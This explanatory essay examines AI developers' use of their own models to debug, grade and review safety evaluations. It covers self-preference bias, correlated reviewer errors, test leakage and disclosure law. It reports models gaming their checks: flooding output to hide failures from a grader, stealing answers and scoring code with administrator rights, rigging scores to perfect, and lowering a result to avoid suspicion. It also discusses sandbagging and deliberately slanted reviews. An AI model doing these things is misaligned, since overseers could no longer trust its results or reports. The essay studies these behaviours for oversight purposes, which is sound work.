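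A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, provided a more striking example. Anthropic gave it a task in which an LLM grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and told the model to continue if tests were still failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided that the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing "failed" and produced a large amount of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part the grader could read. Anthropic described such behaviour as very rare and found no long-term deception in its monitoring. But the case shows that a model can try to defeat an evaluator simply because the evaluator is preventing it from finishing a task.

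At least one of the published tests of Opus 4.6 had a flaw. SHADE-Arena measures how well a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and Anthropic had been concerned by the model's high score. The company later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in other experiments. METR did not suggest that Opus 4.6 had caused the flaw, and test code written by people can also be faulty.

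Judging the practice fairly would require comparing the errors in tests that staff debugged with AI with those in tests they debugged alone to the same deadline. AI help might reduce the total number of errors. Newer models also seem more honest about their work. On Anthropic's measure of how often models misreport their own coding, Opus 4.8 misreported about a fifth as often as Claude Mythos Preview and a seventeenth as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

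### What METR received and criticised

Anthropic gave METR the full Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, including five passages it removed from the public version, and a draft of its internal Alignment Stress-Testing review. It also answered more than two dozen questions from METR. Before METR published its review, Anthropic read the first draft and improved the report, and METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

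METR's list of the material it received does not include the evaluation code or logs of what staff had asked Opus 4.6 to do with it. METR also did not discuss Anthropic's disclosure about debugging. So although its review is good evidence about the overall argument, it can't show which tests the model changed.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review. METR reworded one minor point, and it wants to end the general veto in future. If an outside reviewer discovered undisclosed AI use, such a veto could keep the discovery from the public.

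METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is valuable because the model could not have influenced it by changing Anthropic's test code.

METR recommended that Anthropic broadly analyze how its staff use AI and what opportunities for sabotage this creates, and that it monitor nearly all Claude Code use instead of 10%. Both measures would also help to trace AI use in safety reviews. If Anthropic picked the 10% of sessions at random, a model that tampered with tests in three sessions had a 73% chance (0.9³) of going unmonitored in all three. By May, Anthropic reported that it was monitoring most internal traffic, including evaluation transcripts.

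METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had provided very limited evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The company's main evidence was its survey of 16 employees. The survey was a useful safeguard in one respect, because faulty test code can't change what employees have seen a model do at work, but it was weak for other reasons.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 surveyed staff thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had called this likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR warned that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though they may also have misunderstood the question the first time. Even if all 16 had answered "no" from the start, a random sample of that size could not rule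 out, at 95% confidence, that 17% of staff disagreed.

In May, METR published a separate review of the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. It criticised the staff survey's size, wording and answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

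No one has reported any link between these errors and AI use. But METR could find the miscounted answer because it could compare a published number with the responses behind it. Nobody outside Anthropic can similarly check the code that Opus 4.6 repaired.

### Later system cards

Anthropic's later system cards describe some uses of AI more precisely, and most of these involved a model other than the one being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment section for the Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cards, and later asked Mythos 5 to do the same for the Opus 5 card.

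The Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, includes the resulting comment. Mythos Preview found no false statements in the draft and called it "broadly accurate and candid", but made three suggestions. The most important concerned the model's growing habit of speculating about how its work would be graded. Anthropic had concluded that this habit had not made the model's outward behaviour worse. Mythos Preview suggested acknowledging that no test specifically measured "training-gaming", where a model behaves well in training because it expects a reward for doing so. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

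An early attempt at the exercise also exposed a problem with AI reviewers. Mythos Preview came across its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic then told the model to avoid discussions of earlier reviews. Readers know this only because Anthropic described the procedure as well as the verdict. If a safety critic privately asked a model for a second opinion, nobody else would know whether the model had copied an earlier opinion.

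Mythos Preview had access to many internal Slack channels, so it could compare the draft with what employees had told each other. It could not have found AI use that nobody had mentioned there. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects that many of the evaluators belong to the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

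Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts for the Opus 4.8 card and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour in each was. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. This disclosure is much more useful than the February one because a reader can tell which finding depended on which model and where people checked its work.

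| Document (2026) | Disclosed use of AI | Model that did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 card, February | Debugging evaluation code, analysing results, fixing problems | Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.7 card | Reviewing the draft alignment section | Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.8 card, May | Reviewing the draft alignment section | Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.8 card, May | Summarising and rating training transcripts | Opus 4.7 |

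However, the contents list of the Opus 4.8 card has no section corresponding to the February disclosure about evaluation code. Anthropic's staff probably hadn't stopped using Claude for this work, since Claude was writing most of the company's code by then. They may have used an older model on the tests, or Anthropic may have considered the practice too ordinary by then for a separate section, much as employees stop mentioning an AI tool once they use it all day.

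### OpenAI's announcement about GPT-5.3-Codex

In the same week that Anthropic disclosed its use of Opus 4.6 as a potential risk, OpenAI presented a similar practice as an achievement. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment, and "diagnose test results and evaluations".

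Some news headlines turned this into a claim that the model had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement, because other software companies were already using AI for similar tasks. Most of OpenAI's examples were about research and product development. In one, the model wrote simple classifiers to estimate how often it asked users clarifying questions and how much progress it made, then ran them on session logs and reported the results. The "evaluations" in the announcement may not have included safety tests.

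OpenAI's safety document, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), was published on the same day but does not mention that early versions of the model helped to diagnose evaluations. It does disclose a narrower use of AI. When outside testers submitted prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, OpenAI had GPT-5.2, not the model under test, grade the results.

OpenAI disclosed the other use in a product announcement, but someone who relied only on the system card would not know about it. If the early versions did help with safety tests, the people who most needed this information were the least likely to see it. A company can therefore be open about using AI and still leave a gap in its safety evidence.

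OpenAI reported more extensive monitoring than Anthropic had at the time. It had begun monitoring its internally deployed models five months earlier and had since expanded the system to cover all internal use of Codex through standard tools. The system was designed to find misbehaving models, and it checked conversations only afterwards, so it could not prevent harm. But its records might also help OpenAI work out where Codex had affected a test.

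Anthropic's franker account attracted criticism partly because it gave critics more specific details to object to. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that "we can't simply punish the most transparent", and both he and Wildeford wanted stronger outside evaluation. The experiments on trust similarly found that people who admit using AI are trusted less. If companies expect the same reaction, voluntary disclosure will probably remain patchy.

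### Legal duties to disclose

Neither of the two main sets of rules for such reports specifically requires developers to disclose how they used AI in their evaluations. These rules are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, both from 2025. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so.

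Under SB 53, large developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers do not have to disclose what role their own model played in the assessments.

Two other provisions of SB 53 come closer. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, for example by tampering with its own tests. But a developer could describe its general approach to this risk without listing the tests on which staff used a model. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break that rule by presenting a model's grades as the judgement of human experts. It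 would be harder to show that a developer broke it by not saying whether a model debugged the code.

The EU code requires more detail about methods. Developers that sign its safety chapter must report to the EU's AI Office on each model that poses systemic risk, including how they conducted and scored their evaluations. A description of scoring that left out an AI grader would be hard to defend as complete. It is much less clear whether a developer must also mention AI help with debugging or analysing results. The full report goes to the regulator, so the public might not learn about the AI use even if the developer described it thoroughly.

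Both sets of rules also depend on the company knowing how its staff ran the tests. If a tester never tells anyone that a model graded the answers, the people who write the official report will describe the scoring incorrectly without meaning to. To comply reliably with even a general duty to describe its methods, a developer would need its own rule that staff record AI use while they work.

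## What changes when the reviewer's tool is the model under review

In a safety review, the reviewer's tool may be the model under test, as it was when Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug evaluations of Opus 4.6. The sales figures in an unapproved spreadsheet, by contrast, don't affect how it adds them up. Even without a hidden aim, the model might grade its own answers too generously, miss the same flaws as the tools that other reviewers use, or pass test questions on to its successors. There is much less evidence on whether a model would deliberately skew a verdict.

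### Separating self-preference from quality

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. It is hard to demonstrate because the outputs must be shown to be equally good, since a strong model that prefers its own answer to a weak model's may be right.

Panickssery and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2024, when they had GPT-4 and two weaker models score summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. Their forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* explains how they normalised the scores. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, Claude 2's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. A score below 0.5 shows that GPT-4 scored its own summary higher, but that summary may have been better.

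Researchers then looked for an independent standard. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming. In these tasks, a model's preference for its own answer is harmful only if that answer is objectively worse. The paper found that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the scores a judge gave its own responses with independent "gold" judgements of those responses.

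Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that can't solve a question often can't recognise the right answer either, so it may choose its own wrong answer by guesswork. They therefore added a control, in which the judge saw another model's wrong answer in place of its own. Self-preference is the rate at which the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one, minus the rate at which it prefers another model's wrong answer to the same better one. A judge that picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time looks very biased, but if it also picks other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points are self-preference.

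With this control, only 10.4% of the bias measured in four earlier experiments remained across 37,448 comparisons. The 2024 result on news summaries disappeared. GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones, although this rests on fewer than 200 cases. Some larger models still showed self-preference. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 points for Qwen2.5 72B.

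Newer models also favor their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether computer code would pass 5,685 tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. On tests that the code had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own code 1.8 times as often as code from unrelated models, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often.

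The figure for GPT-5 sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 so rarely passed other models' faulty code that even a few lenient verdicts on its own code would produce a high ratio. It was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The faults in its own code were probably also subtler. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it could easily misread it again when it judged the code. In a safety review, this would do the same damage as favouritism, because the model would approve the mistakes it tends to make.

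### Relatives and labels

A tester could avoid having the model grade itself by using an older model from the same developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges also favour models from their own family, using 9,312 judgements by four families of older open-weight models. They kept the family that wrote the answer fixed and changed the judge. Each family's answers did better with a judge from the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

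After correcting for answer quality, Awuni and colleagues found that the Qwen and Yi judges had the same bias toward their own families, 7.6 points. The more obvious method, comparing how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others, would have wrongly put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and zero for Yi, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found a similar result for Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points more than human labels and six unrelated judges would justify. Neither model is recent, but the result is a reason for caution when one Claude model grades another.

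Telling a model that it wrote something can change its verdict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200. The models then judged the choices, so writing style could not reveal who had made them. Two judges barely distinguished between the choices, with at least 81% of their ratings falling on two neighbouring scores. After excluding these two and accounting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference when the choices were unlabelled.

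They then labelled some of the choices "your own selection" and others "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten models gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and was the same whether or not the label was true.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related effect in agents, where models rated an action they had just taken as safer than the same action presented neutrally. A tester could run into this by asking a coding agent to fix a test's scoring software and then asking, in the same session, whether the fix is safe. Opening a new session and presenting the change without naming its author should help.

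Anthropic checks for such favouritism because Claude models review many of the transcripts in its alignment assessments. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, it had models score transcripts of an agent's behaviour after telling them that the agent was either Claude or another leading model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told that the agent was Claude. The difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and too small to distinguish from zero for an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

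These results partly answer Mowshowitz, who asked how anyone can trust an evaluation in which Claude always evaluates Claude. But a different, smaller model had written all the transcripts, so the test measured only the effect of the label, not whether a Claude model favours work whose style it recognises. The results also apply only to Anthropic's grading instructions. If a tester privately asks a model to grade "what you did", nobody else can find out that the wording may have raised the score.

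The danger of lenient self-grading depends on the test. If a model grades its own laboratory protocols too generously, it will look more capable of helping with a weapon than it is, and the developer might adopt stricter safeguards than necessary. If it is equally lenient in grading its own deception or rule-breaking, it will look safer than it is. Undisclosed self-grading is therefore a greater concern in tests of alignment than in most tests of dangerous abilities.

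### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

A second reviewer is valuable because they may notice what the first missed. If each of two reviewers misses a serious flaw with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the probability that both miss it is *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability that two independent reviewers both miss a serious flaw. The second term adds the extra cases in which they fail together, for instance because they trust the same faulty assumption. The results below assume that each reviewer misses 30% of serious flaws.

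| Correlation *r* | Both miss the flaw | Reduction from adding the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 points |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 14.7 points |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 8.4 points |
| 1 | 30% | None |

At a correlation of *r* = 0.6, the second reviewer provides only 40% of the benefit that an independent one would. When staff don't disclose that they used AI, the officer counting the reviews doesn't know how correlated they are. An officer who receives critiques from two experienced employees may reasonably assume that they thought separately. If both employees pasted the safety case into the same model and tidied up its answer, the officer has something much closer to one review than two.

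The error grows with the number of reviewers. Five independent reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws would all miss a given flaw 0.24% of the time. If three of them secretly submit the same model's answer, the group has only three independent opinions, and the chance rises to 2.7%, about 11 times as high.

Human reviewers' misses are usually correlated too, because colleagues at one company have read the same papers and some flaws are hard for anybody to see. The relevant comparison is therefore between the correlation that AI produces and the one that already exists among human reviewers.

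### How similar models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

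When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grading model overestimated less accurate models because it marked an answer correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. It also underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A safety reviewer who uses an older model to grade a stronger new one could therefore underestimate the new model's dangerous abilities.

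Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. In its simplest form, the measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two models with the same accuracy, this simple version of the measure equals the *r* in the two-reviewer formula. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was.

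Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own. They found this for all nine judges, even after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged. In one example, a large Qwen model estimated a small Qwen model's accuracy at 71% and a large Llama model's at 67%, but on the multiple-choice version of the test they scored 41% and 51%, respectively.

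Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from criticising a safety case. Peer review is closer, and Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern there in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were in wording and content. The average similarity was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones. The gap widened when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries alone don't explain it.

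The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. The 0.49 figure shouldn't be used in the two-reviewer formula because it describes overall scores, not missed flaws, and two reviewers can give a paper the same score for different reasons. But if the AI reviewers also overlooked the same problems, a critic who secretly used one would add less to the review than the officers expected.

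The effect was much smaller in ICLR's real reviews. Reviews that Pangram's classifier labelled fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across different papers, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. Some of those other reviews also involved AI, which may have narrowed the gap.

Baumann and colleagues also showed that authors can exploit AI reviewers without hiding instructions in a paper. They gave an LLM a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers scored the new version 0.45 points higher on average, although the science had not improved. The same thing could happen to a safety case by accident. An author might revise a draft until a model raises no more objections, and a critic might then privately ask the same model for objections. The lack of objections would be very weak evidence that the safety case is sound, but the critic might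 report that they had looked for weaknesses and found none.

### Test questions that reach later models

A test of ability is less useful if the model has already seen the answers. For this reason, Pombal and colleagues used only programming problems from after 4 January 2025, which fewer models could have encountered in training. Safety testers often keep their questions private instead, and a reviewer's chatbot could undermine this precaution:

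1. A tester pastes a question and its marking guide into a model to get help with grading.
2. The provider stores the conversation.
3. The conversation, or text based on it, enters the training data of a later model.
4. The later model recalls the answer during a test.

The second and third steps depend on the provider's terms and the account settings, so a personal account is usually riskier than one the developer controls. A safety test could plausibly leak through a reviewer's chatbot, but nobody appears to have documented a case, and there is no estimate of how often it happens.

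A secret test question could also end up in training data even if nobody trains on private chats. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 partly on synthetic data generated by other models. If a tester asks a model for 50 variations on a secret question and saves them in a shared folder, a colleague might later include them in such a dataset without knowing where they came from. Some test makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but the string doesn't help if a tester copies only the question.

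Even a small leak can change a score. Suppose a model would score 40% on a 100-question test, but ten of the questions leak. If it gets all ten right and 40% of the other 90, it scores 46%. An apparent six-point improvement over its predecessor would then be entirely due to the leak.

As with self-preference, the direction of the error depends on the test. Leaked answers to a capability test make a model look more capable, which would usually make the developer more cautious about a dangerous ability. A leaked alignment test is worse, because a model that recognises the scenario may behave well only during the test.

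Pasting a test question into the model under review usually can't change that model's score, because its training is already over, but it could compromise tests of its successors. An agent with access to the testing software, however, might find the answers and use them immediately. Anthropic saw something similar when Mythos Preview took one of the company's tests of AI research ability. The model used administrator rights to find the correct answers and the scoring code, then used them to build unfairly accurate predictions. It was taking the test, not helping a reviewer, but staff who let a model debug its own tests may give it the same kind of access.

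A record of AI use would at least let the developer retire the exposed questions. Without one, the developer may keep using them for years.

### Deliberately shaded judgements

More alarmingly, a misaligned model could distort a review on purpose. If a reviewer asked it to criticise the case for its own release, it might leave out the strongest objection. To do this, it would need a goal that its release would advance, an understanding of what the review is for, and the ability to mislead without being caught. It could easily recognise itself, because a safety report normally names the model it is about.

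There is evidence for some parts of this story, but not for the whole of it.

| Behaviour | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Rating work more generously because of a label that attributes it to the model | Observed in experiments |
| Cheating on a test or hiding failures from a grader to finish a task | Observed occasionally |
| Making a test result look less suspicious to a possible human reviewer | Observed in one Mythos Preview transcript |
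| Misjudging a safety case on purpose to get a model released | Conjecture |

The Mythos Preview transcript comes from a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for signs of sandbagging, and a researcher reviewed the 20 it rated most suspicious. Most had a harmless explanation, such as the model refusing to cheat and accepting a lower score. In two, the model had tampered with the scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores.

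In the most worrying case, the one with the stolen answers, the model chose a less accurate submission because a nearly perfect one might look like cheating. Anthropic stressed that this was not typical sandbagging, because the model was trying to avoid suspicion rather than appear less capable. Still, it considered how a person might interpret the result and changed the result accordingly, which is one of the abilities a model would need to slant a review.

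The researcher checked only transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 had flagged, so the check can't show how many cases the grader missed. The same limitation applies to undisclosed grading, but readers can allow for it here because Anthropic named the grader and described the procedure.

In September, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. It also found that the model was among the best it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The second finding makes the first somewhat less reassuring.

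Deliberate shading by the model is therefore a reason to take precautions, but it is not a good explanation for any review that has gone wrong so far. Ordinary leniency and shared mistakes are more likely, and they are reason enough to find out which model a reviewer used.

### Whether a rival's model restores independence

The simplest precaution is to review a model with one from another developer, such as using a Claude model to grade GPT-6.2 Astra, so that the verdict doesn't depend on one company's training alone. A competitor's model can't favour its own output, because it isn't grading any, and it is less likely to share any hidden goal that came from the other company's training.

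Using a different developer's model does less to prevent shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models on two leaderboards. On the one with 71 models, many of them commercial, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. On the other leaderboard, where the models' designs were public, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6. Using a different developer's model therefore helps, but how much depends on the models.

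Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing each of 130 models only with models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, the strongest rival model, which a reviewer would naturally choose, may also be one of the least independent. But the study tested older models on multiple-choice questions, and leading models in late 2026 may differ more on long, open-ended work such as criticising a safety case.

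Evidence from written criticism also suggests that different AI models are not fully independent reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared individual points in reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. When the two points came from different AI models, 20.9% of pairs made the same criticism, compared with 3.4% when they came from different people. Some agreement is good, because two competent reviewers should both notice an obvious error. But if an officer wants a second reader to find different problems, another person seems a better choice than another model.

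Using several models helps a little more. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of judges from five model families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or improved, but some bias remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and less from the variety of families.

Staff at companies such as Google and Meta may also have only limited access to rival tools, and few developers would want to send a competitor an unpublished safety case. Employees who do so secretly might gain some independence but cause a serious leak. An approved arrangement with a rival, or an outside evaluator who uses several models, could provide the same independence with less risk.

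### Flaws that AI finds and people miss

A reviewer's accuracy matters as well as their independence. A fully independent person who misses most flaws may be less useful than an accurate model whose mistakes overlap with other reviewers'.

If the two reviewers miss flaws with different probabilities, *p* and *q*, the chance that both miss one is *pq* + *r*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)), where *r* is the correlation between their misses. Suppose a human critic misses 30% of serious flaws. If an independent colleague also misses 30%, both will miss 9% of them. If the second reviewer is instead a model that misses 10%, and its misses correlate at 0.4 with the critic's, both will miss 8.5%, so the model is slightly more useful despite being less independent.

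AI reviewers seem to find things that people overlook. Baumann and colleagues describe how the AAAI conference provided AI-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors and raising new points. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. *PRAIB* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews, suggests that leading models can complement human reviewers by consistently engaging with a paper's mathematics and sometimes noticing formal structures that people miss.

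A developer that banned AI from safety reviews would lose this help. It would do better to add the model openly as an extra reviewer. A reviewer who uses the model secretly may submit its opinion in place of their own, and the officer would still count that opinion as human.

### Checks that disclosure makes possible

If the officers know that a critic used a model, they can test how far to rely on the result, for example by planting flaws in copies of old safety cases and giving the copies to both the model and human critics. Suppose the model and a human critic each miss 30 of 100 planted flaws, including 20 that both miss. Rearranging the two-reviewer formula gives *r* = (0.20 − 0.30²)/(0.30 × 0.70), or about 0.52. The developer would then know that the two together miss about 20% of such flaws, rather than the 9% expected from independent reviewers. Planted flaws may be easier to find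 than real ones, so the miss rates for real flaws are probably higher.

Other checks are cheaper:

- The developer can remove the model's name from the safety case, or replace it with a rival's, and see whether the verdict changes.
- It can reverse the order of two answers before asking which is better. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55% of comparisons produced a different winner after such a swap, so a single verdict was often worthless.
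- It can have people grade a random sample, including answers that the model considered harmless.

These checks work best if the critic has kept the original prompt and answer. A critic who reconstructs the prompt from memory may leave out the phrase that influenced the model, such as a remark that they already found the argument convincing.
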